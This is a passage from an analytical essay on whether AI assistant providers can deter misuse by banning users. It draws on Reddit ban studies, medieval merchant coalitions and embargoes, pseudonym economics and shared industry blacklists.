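When providers differ in strictness, users sort themselves by how much they would gain from misuse. Suppose one assistant enforces its rules and is worth $100 a month, as in the earlier example, and a close rival worth $95 tolerates misuse. Moving still takes $50 worth of time, which at δ = 0.9 is equivalent to $5 a month. Users who would gain more than $10 a month from misuse do better by switching than by staying and keeping the rules, and those who would gain less stay.

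For the users who leave, the value of a permissive rival includes what they can gain from misuse there. If they gain $20 a month from misuse, the rival is worth $115 to them. A ban by the strict provider then leaves them $85 better off, even after the cost of moving, than if they had stayed and kept the rules. The ban makes them switch, which would have benefited them anyway.

When offenders leave for a rival assistant, the strict provider records fewer violations, which looks like success. The total across both assistants may stay the same or even rise, because the rival tolerates more.

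The provider may still want this result, because it no longer takes part in the misuse and the offenders may have to use a worse model. If they do, exclusion leaves them less able to do harm, even though it doesn't deter them.

In groups of people, offenders have a reason to stay near those who cooperate. *Mobility and Cooperation* reports public goods experiments in which participants could change groups. The more cooperative participants kept moving away from the less cooperative ones, who kept trying to follow them to live off their contributions. By contrast, someone who uses an AI assistant to write fake complaints has no need to be near well-behaved users, and would follow them to another assistant only if it had a better model.

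### What Reddit's bans changed

Bans by social media sites offer evidence of how people react when they can go elsewhere. In 2015 Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, closed several of them for harassment. These included r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and the racist r/CoonTown, which had over 20,000. Members could still use the rest of the site.

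*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared members of these two forums with similar users who had not belonged to them. It measured hate speech by counting hateful words that were typical of the banned forums. More accounts than expected stopped using Reddit. Members who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech than before, and hate speech did not increase significantly in the forums they moved to.

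r/fatpeoplehate's members did try to carry on. According to *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018), they set up replacement forums and flooded into existing ones, but could neither rebuild their community nor take over another. Moderators and other users pushed back. The ban might have achieved less on a site where nobody else enforced the norm, and a rival assistant may be such a place for a banned user.

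The 80% figure probably exaggerates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier research counted posts in the banned forums in people's previous behaviour. Closing a forum removes those posts even if its members behave as before elsewhere.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem when they studied a larger ban. In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums for hateful content but did not suspend their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified about 189,000 people who had commented in 112 of the larger forums earlier that year, and looked only at what these people wrote elsewhere on Reddit. After the ban, their comments contained about 20% fewer slurs. Their use of slurs also fell relative to that of other people in the same discussions, so moving to politer forums does not fully explain the drop.

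The most active members of the banned forums stayed on Reddit and wrote 10% more comments in its other forums than they otherwise would have. That increase came from users of left-wing forums, while the fall in slurs came from users of right-wing ones, so these were largely different people.

Fear of a further sanction is only one possible reason for the change. People may have lost a place that encouraged them to use slurs, or learned what Reddit would tolerate. The size of the fall did not depend on how much of their activity had been in the banned forums, which is odd if losing something they valued caused the fall. An assistant's refusal might also teach users a rule they did not know, which could change their behaviour even if they had an equally good alternative.

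A study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, which Di Lizia and Shevchenko summarise, comes closer to testing an individual sanction. It compared people whose posts fell just on either side of the threshold for moderation. Those whose posts Facebook acted on were temporarily less likely to break its rules. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the sanction probably caused the difference. The study covers only behaviour on Facebook, and people may have taken their other posts to different sites.

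Reddit also tried a milder measure, quarantining some forums by hiding them from search results and showing visitors a warning. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reports earlier findings that this greatly reduced the number of new members but had limited effects on how existing members behaved. A refusal that causes users no real loss may similarly deter people who were only curious without changing how committed offenders behave.

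### Where the excluded communities went

Studies of a single site cannot show whether hate speech declined or moved elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledged that Reddit's 2015 ban may have moved it. According to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, they believed that many users who left had joined an unmoderated network, and that the ban had made them "someone else's problem".

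Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women and their own looks for their lack of relationships, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. The table compares the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

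| | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after | Posts per user before | Posts per user after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 37 | 69 |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 | 20 | 181 |

The_Donald lost about half of its active users and Incels lost almost nine tenths, even though both had leaders who organised the move from Reddit to new sites. The_Donald's moderators had prepared their site months earlier, advertised it on Reddit and let people reserve their old usernames. The new sites were free to visit, so for many members a small inconvenience or the loss of the wider Reddit audience was enough to stop them from following.

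Total posting fell much less than the number of users, and for Incels the raw total rose. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the measures reduced posting and the number of newcomers in both communities. Posts per user rose mainly because the members who moved were the most active ones. The researchers found that people who used the same name on both sites posted less after moving than before.

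This is the sorting we would expect from the earlier example, since those who valued the activity most were the most willing to go to the trouble of moving. Members of the new The_Donald site also became more hostile towards their opponents, and their language showed more signs of radicalisation. Most of the changes among Incels were not statistically significant. A smaller community may therefore do more harm per member, but nobody has established whether the total harm went up or down.

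Later research is similarly mixed. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) cites evidence that some members of banned communities became more toxic even when they stayed on the same platform. Users of r/The_Donald also shared more links to low-quality sources after Reddit acted against the community. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko's review, a stricter Twitter policy in 2020 reduced racist hate speech there but may have worsened it on alternative platforms.

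Some communities have moved more than once. Supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory went from Reddit to Voat, a more permissive imitation of it, and later to another site, Poal. A user would have less trouble switching assistants, because they do not need anyone to come with them.

This difference makes the Reddit figures a poor guide to the effect of banning users from an assistant. People who leave a forum lose most of their readers and replies if the others stay behind, but someone planning a smear campaign with an assistant loses no audience by switching to another. The share of banned assistant users who give up is therefore probably lower than the half of The_Donald's users who disappeared, unless those banned also lose valuable work or cannot find a good enough model.

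Researchers would also find it harder to count users who switch assistants after a ban. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* cautions that people who talk about another platform have not necessarily moved there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used public usernames and could match only about 20% of users on the new The_Donald site and 13% on the new Incels site with Reddit accounts. Conversations with assistants are private, so only the providers could find out whether a user banned by one company had carried on with another.

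## Shared records and joint refusal by several providers

A ban does little to deter misuse when a close rival will serve the banned user. Providers of large assistants could deter more misuse by all refusing anyone whom one of them bans. In the earlier example, leaving the user with only a distant rival would raise the cost of a ban from $95 to $590. But if four of five providers refuse the user and the fifth is almost as good as the assistant the user lost, the four refusals add almost no deterrence.

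Medieval merchants had a similar problem, since cutting off a dishonest partner worked only if other merchants did the same. Economists have modelled how merchants might have coordinated these refusals and how that coordination could fail.

### Why merchants would refuse a known cheat

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders prevented this by forming a coalition whose members hired only each other as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member.

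Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates Greif's model. There are more agents than merchants, and each merchant can hire one agent at a time. An agent's choice depends on these quantities:

- W: the pay that an honest agent receives in each period
- g: what an agent gets by cheating, instead of the pay
- δ: the weight that an agent gives the next period, as before
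- τ: the chance that a merchant has to let an agent go for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct
- h: the chance that an out-of-work agent with a clean record finds a job in a given period

Suppose that agents earn nothing while out of work and that no merchant ever hires a known cheat. The lowest pay that keeps an agent honest is then

W = g[1 − δ + δτ(1 − H)], where H = h/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

H compares the prospects of an unemployed agent with those of an employed one. It is 1 if the unemployed agent is sure to find work at once and 0 if nobody will ever hire them.

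If g is 100, δ is 0.9, τ is 0.1 and h is 0.5, a merchant has to pay an agent with a clean record at least 10.8 per period to keep them honest. For an agent with a record of cheating, H is 0 and the required pay rises to 19.0. The known cheat costs more because staying honest won't help them find another job if they lose this one through bad luck, while an agent with a clean record would soon be rehired. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to prefer agents with clean records, even without sympathy for the merchant who lost money.

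The pay has to be much higher if cheats can find work with merchants who don't know they cheated. The table extends the example to this case, assuming that a cheat who finds a new job cheats again.

| Chance that a cheat finds a new job in a given period | Pay needed to keep an agent honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 |
| 5% | 15.7 |
| 10% | 20.6 |
| 25% | 35.2 |
| 50% | 59.5 |

If an agent is worth 30 per period to a merchant, hiring one stops being worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 20%. Users of assistants are near the bottom of the table because a banned user can usually find another provider at once. The threat of a ban would deter them only if the assistant were worth far more to them than it would need to be if rivals refused them too.

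However, merchants' selfish reason for refusing cheats does not apply to providers. A merchant who hires a known cheat has to turn away a cheaper agent. A provider can serve a banned user without turning anyone else away, and can charge everyone the same fee. It may still refuse the user because it expects more misbehavior, but this is a different reason from the merchants', since Greif's model does not treat past cheating as a sign of bad character.

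Harbord also found a gap in the model. If only the victim knows that an agent cheated, the victim gains nothing by replacing that agent, so if finding a new one costs even a little, the victim does better to keep the cheat. Agents who realise this will always cheat. The arrangement therefore works only if every merchant can see every agent's record or replacing an agent costs nothing, and Harbord doubts that either was true of the Maghribis.

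Harbord's solution follows the traders' reported practice of shunning a cheat only until he compensated the victim. If the compensation is at least as large as the gain from cheating but smaller than the loss from never working again, cheats will pay it and cheating brings no profit. Mistakes also do less harm, because a falsely accused agent pays once and returns to work, and the merchants do not gradually run out of agents they are willing to hire. But merchants who receive compensation have a reason to make false accusations. Harbord suggests that the Maghribis limited this by letting members cheat any merchant who had been accused of cheating.

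Providers receive no compensation for banning a user, so they don't face that temptation. They could copy the rest by agreeing on how a banned user can return, for example after a fixed period or after verifying their identity.

### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Almost everything historians know about the Maghribis comes from discarded papers in a synagogue storeroom in Fustat. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, re-examined translations of these papers and rejected Greif's account. They pointed out that the traders went into business with outsiders and took disputes to Jewish courts. Some turned to the Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. They argued that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed.

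Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had always acknowledged the courts. He argued that the question was whether a court could stop a distant agent from misusing someone else's goods. He found that the secondary sources his critics cited on this point mentioned only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, he had calculated that legal activity of any kind made up less than 1% of the documents' content. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because a court that people fear may hear few cases.

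The two sides also disagree about Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained in a letter that nobody in the region would go into partnership with him. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the accusation was made in a court of law, which would make the damage to Abūn's reputation a by-product of legal action. Greif argues that they relied on a translation, and that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather.

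The positions have moved closer. Greif, a party to the dispute, writes in his timeline *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that Edwards and Ogilvie first considered the legal system the main way of enforcing contracts, then one of several, and by 2012 thought the evidence too thin to compare them. In the abstract of their later version, also called *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally, but still deny that there was a coalition.

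The calculation of agents' pay holds regardless of who is right about the history. It shows what merchants would do if everyone knew who had cheated and if a clean record helped agents find their next job. But the dispute weakens the claim that a real group managed without courts. Even in Greif's account, courts supported the system by making cheating public and helping to define it. AI providers compete and write their own usage policies, so they would probably need such support more than a close-knit group of traders did.

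### Why joint refusals leak

Merchants also refused to trade with whole cities. A ruler who had promised to protect foreign merchants could save money by neglecting some of them, or seize their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) asked when the threat of losing trade would prevent this. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model and the history.

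Suppose trade in a city is worth 100 a year when every merchant comes. The city collects 15 in tax, spends 10 on protecting the merchants and keeps 5. If only a share x of the merchants come, trade is worth 100x(2 − x), so the last few merchants add very little to its value.

The city can save 1.25 by leaving an eighth of the merchants unprotected for a year. If only these merchants then stay away, trade falls to 98.4 and the city keeps 0.08 less each year. With a δ of 0.9, these losses add up to 0.70, which is less than the city saved, so the victims' refusal does not deter it. If all the merchants stay away, the city loses 5 every year, or 45 in total, which is enough to deter it.

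But an embargo also rewards merchants who break it, and the reward grows the more closely the others keep to it. If four fifths of the merchants stay away, the rest do 36% of the original trade, or 80% more each than before. The city also has more to lose by cheating any one of them, so they can trust its promises, and it can afford to tax them less.

Merchants dealt with this problem in the Hansa, a league of German trading towns. In 1280 German merchants joined other foreigners in leaving Bruges, which had mistreated them. When they returned two years later, Bruges respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on abusing the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges had no power over German merchants elsewhere, so those merchants might have come to trade during another embargo.

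The towns then began to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of all German trading offices abroad. In 1358 the Hansa imposed an embargo on Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges offered trading privileges to Kampen, a non-member, and Cologne, a member, but only Kampen accepted. Bruges gave in two years later, so the embargo worked even without Kampen's cooperation.

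von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that a guild could have managed without punishing its own members. If it limited its membership and called off an embargo once the city paid compensation, each member would have had sufficient reason to take part. They also show that the need for a guild depends on how the model treats the costs of protection. Under one plausible alternative, individual merchants could deter the city just as well by refusing to return after it had cheated them.

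### Competing for refused users

AI providers have more reason to break a joint refusal than donors in the donation game do, because a provider loses a fee by refusing a customer, while a donor saves money by refusing to give.

Suppose that five similar providers have banned 100,000 people between them, who would each pay $20 a month for an assistant. If all five ignore each other's bans and the users spread out evenly, each provider earns $400,000 a month from them. If four start refusing these users, the fifth can earn $2 million a month by serving them all. It could probably also charge them more, because no other provider would serve them.

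Providers would keep to the agreement only if serving these users cost them more than it earned. Serving someone who is planning a violent attack could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, so a provider has good reason to refuse them whatever its rivals do. It doesn't know whom to refuse, though a shared record could supply that information. Serving someone who has insulted a chatbot, however, costs almost nothing. Joint refusal is therefore most likely to hold for offences that each provider would punish anyway, and least likely where the fear of a ban depends on rivals' cooperation.

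The Hansa could threaten Cologne with exclusion because membership was valuable. AI companies could stop sharing information about threats with a provider that served users the others refused, but a company that profits from being permissive might not mind losing that information. A law that required every provider to refuse certain users would be a stronger threat, at least in the country that passed it.

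Public disapproval may not be much of a threat either, since participants in the Japanese experiments approved of people who helped someone with a bad reputation.

Open-weight models, like Kampen, would still let some users escape a joint refusal, because no agreement between providers can withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded.

### Returning under a new name

A shared record can't keep out banned users who return under new names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with a model in which people meet random partners and can change their names for free. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both defect, each gets 0.

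If players cannot change their names, they can follow a rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. The threat of refusal is enough to sustain full cooperation if players have at least an even chance of playing another round. If players can change names freely, a defector can take a new one and meet partners who trust newcomers.

In theory, people could still cooperate fully if a single defection by anyone led everybody to defect forever. But then one mistake, or one person who enjoyed causing trouble, would end cooperation permanently. A more robust arrangement puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects against them, so the newcomer gets −1 where an established player would get 1. A player who defects and starts again under a new name therefore loses 2 after gaining only 1 from the defection.

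Honest newcomers face this initial distrust too. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than this one. As long as people can easily take new names, some distrust of strangers is unavoidable, which gives providers another reason to limit what new accounts can do.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but it shuts out people for whom the service is worth little. A monthly subscription doesn't work as an entry fee, because a banned user who opens a new account pays $20 for a month of service they would have paid for anyway. A deposit that users lose when a provider bans them would be more effective, but much harder on poor users.

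Friedman and Resnick preferred a different solution, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted body gives each person a single pseudonym for each "arena", such as a group of related forums, and cryptography keeps the pseudonym separate from the person's real name. If several online support groups count as one arena, someone expelled from one group for deceiving its members could lose access to the others. In principle, all AI assistants could form one arena.

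*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for an internet full of convincing AI accounts. A government or another trusted issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, perhaps after checking a document or meeting them in person. The holder can prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each service sees its own pseudonym for that person, which stays the same on every visit, so the service can recognise somebody it has banned.

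This would make one provider's bans much harder to evade, but it would not help several providers refuse the same person. By design, services cannot link a person's pseudonyms, even if they collude with each other and the issuer, so a provider could not match the pseudonyms on another's ban list to its own users. Providers could avoid this only by treating all their assistants as a single service, and users would then lose the separation that the credentials are supposed to guarantee.

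Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. If a provider accepted credentials from three issuers, someone with all three could return twice after a first ban. People might also borrow or buy credentials from others. Returning in either way would still be harder than registering a new email address, and the added difficulty deters some people even if it does not stop the most determined.

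### What companies share now

Companies share most about child sexual abuse. American law requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Companies can also warn one another through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry body. They exchange signals, such as usernames and email addresses, from accounts that broke their child-safety rules. The first participants included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. A company that receives a signal does not have to ban anyone and is supposed to investigate for itself.

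The conditions for cooperation are unusually good here because companies agree on what the offence is, no respectable company wants these customers, and the law already requires reports. A rule against cruelty to chatbots has none of these advantages, and few other norms have all three.

For other offences, companies mostly share information about methods. OpenAI's threat reports describe how banned accounts operated, and a rival can use them to look for similar activity among its own users. The reports can help several companies disrupt the same operation, but they do little to make an individual fear being refused by every provider, because rivals may not learn which users to refuse, as in the Takaichi case.

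### Whether different assistants would agree

If one provider bans a user and sends the evidence to another, whose own model reviews it, the two models may reach different verdicts. This brings back the problem of private assessment. The models that Pires, Samson and colleagues tested differed on whether it is acceptable to refuse someone bad, a judgement a provider must make when deciding whether a rival's refusal was justified. But those tests used short, simple examples, so they do not show how often today's models would agree about a long conversation on, say, network security.

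More agreement is not always better, because models can agree by making the same mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the users under review are offenders and that each of two models judges 90% of users correctly, whether they are offenders or not. Of the users whom the first model flags, only 32% are offenders, because there are so many more innocent users to misjudge. How much a second opinion helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes:

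| Second model | How often the two models agree | Share of users flagged by both who are offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its mistakes independently | 82% | 81% |
| Repeats half of the first model's mistakes | 90% | 47% |
| Copies the first model's verdict | 100% | 32% |

Providers that train similar models on similar data may get results close to those in the second row, even if each conducts its own review. If they import one another's ban lists, they get the results in the third row. Five companies refusing the same person would then look like overwhelming evidence of guilt, even though only one of them had examined the case.

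### Objections to a shared blacklist

A mistaken ban does limited damage while the user can switch to another provider. Under a joint refusal, the same mistake would shut them out of every provider. In the earlier example, an innocent user with no other assistant available would lose $900 instead of $95.

It can also be hard to undo a bad record once others have copied it. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared himself of the embezzlement charge but had little success keeping or expanding his circle of business partners. The same could happen to a user if the first provider reversed its ban and the others failed to update their lists. The others could not easily correct the record on their own, since they would have seen little or none of the original evidence.

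A fair system would need someone to hear appeals and the power to make every provider follow the decision. Medieval merchants had something like this. During a Genoese embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz, the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and travelled home through Tabriz. His father explained this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because he had carried no merchandise. An automatic system that checked only where he had been would have found him guilty.

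Sharing records also threatens privacy. To recognise a banned user, providers would have to exchange something that identifies that person, such as a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. People ask assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would stop asking if one company could pass its judgement of them to all the others. Friedman and Resnick point out that support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions that lack better tools will adopt systems that link people's legal identities to a complete record of what they do online. A blacklist covering every assistant would be a step towards such a system, although providers could limit the harm by sharing only the most serious cases and deleting the records after a fixed time.

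Competition law may rule out the strongest kind of joint refusal, in which providers agree to refuse the same people. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress manufacturers and designers, organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It fined members who broke the boycott and ran tribunals to decide which garments were copies. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycott was illegal, and rejected the guild's argument that it was protecting its members from theft. American courts now judge many joint refusals by their effects, so providers with good safety reasons might have a better chance in court. Even so, such an agreement would carry a greater legal risk than exchanging warnings and deciding separately.

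Courts and regulators are suspicious of such agreements partly because companies can use them against competitors. The merchant guilds of the Hansa made trade safer for their members, but once those members' rights were secure, the guilds turned to crushing rival groups of traders. Von der Fehr and Harbord note that some historians think guilds colluded with rulers from the start to restrict trade at everyone else's expense. Large AI companies could likewise write a standard for refusing users that small competitors could not afford to meet, or treat a provider as irresponsible mainly because it charged less.

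Finally, a joint refusal can deprive people of something they need. The embargo that Bremen refused to join cut off Norway's supplies of grain, flour, vegetables and beer, in retaliation for an attack on a German ship. According to a chronicler, the resulting famine was so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. Most of those who went hungry had presumably never attacked anyone. Losing every AI assistant would be far less serious than famine, but people increasingly rely on assistants for their work, and some disabled people use them to read, write or communicate. Providers could avoid much of this harm by jointly withholding only the features that a person had misused, such as help with network intrusion, while each continued to help with everything else. However, offenders would then have less to lose, so the threat would deter fewer people.
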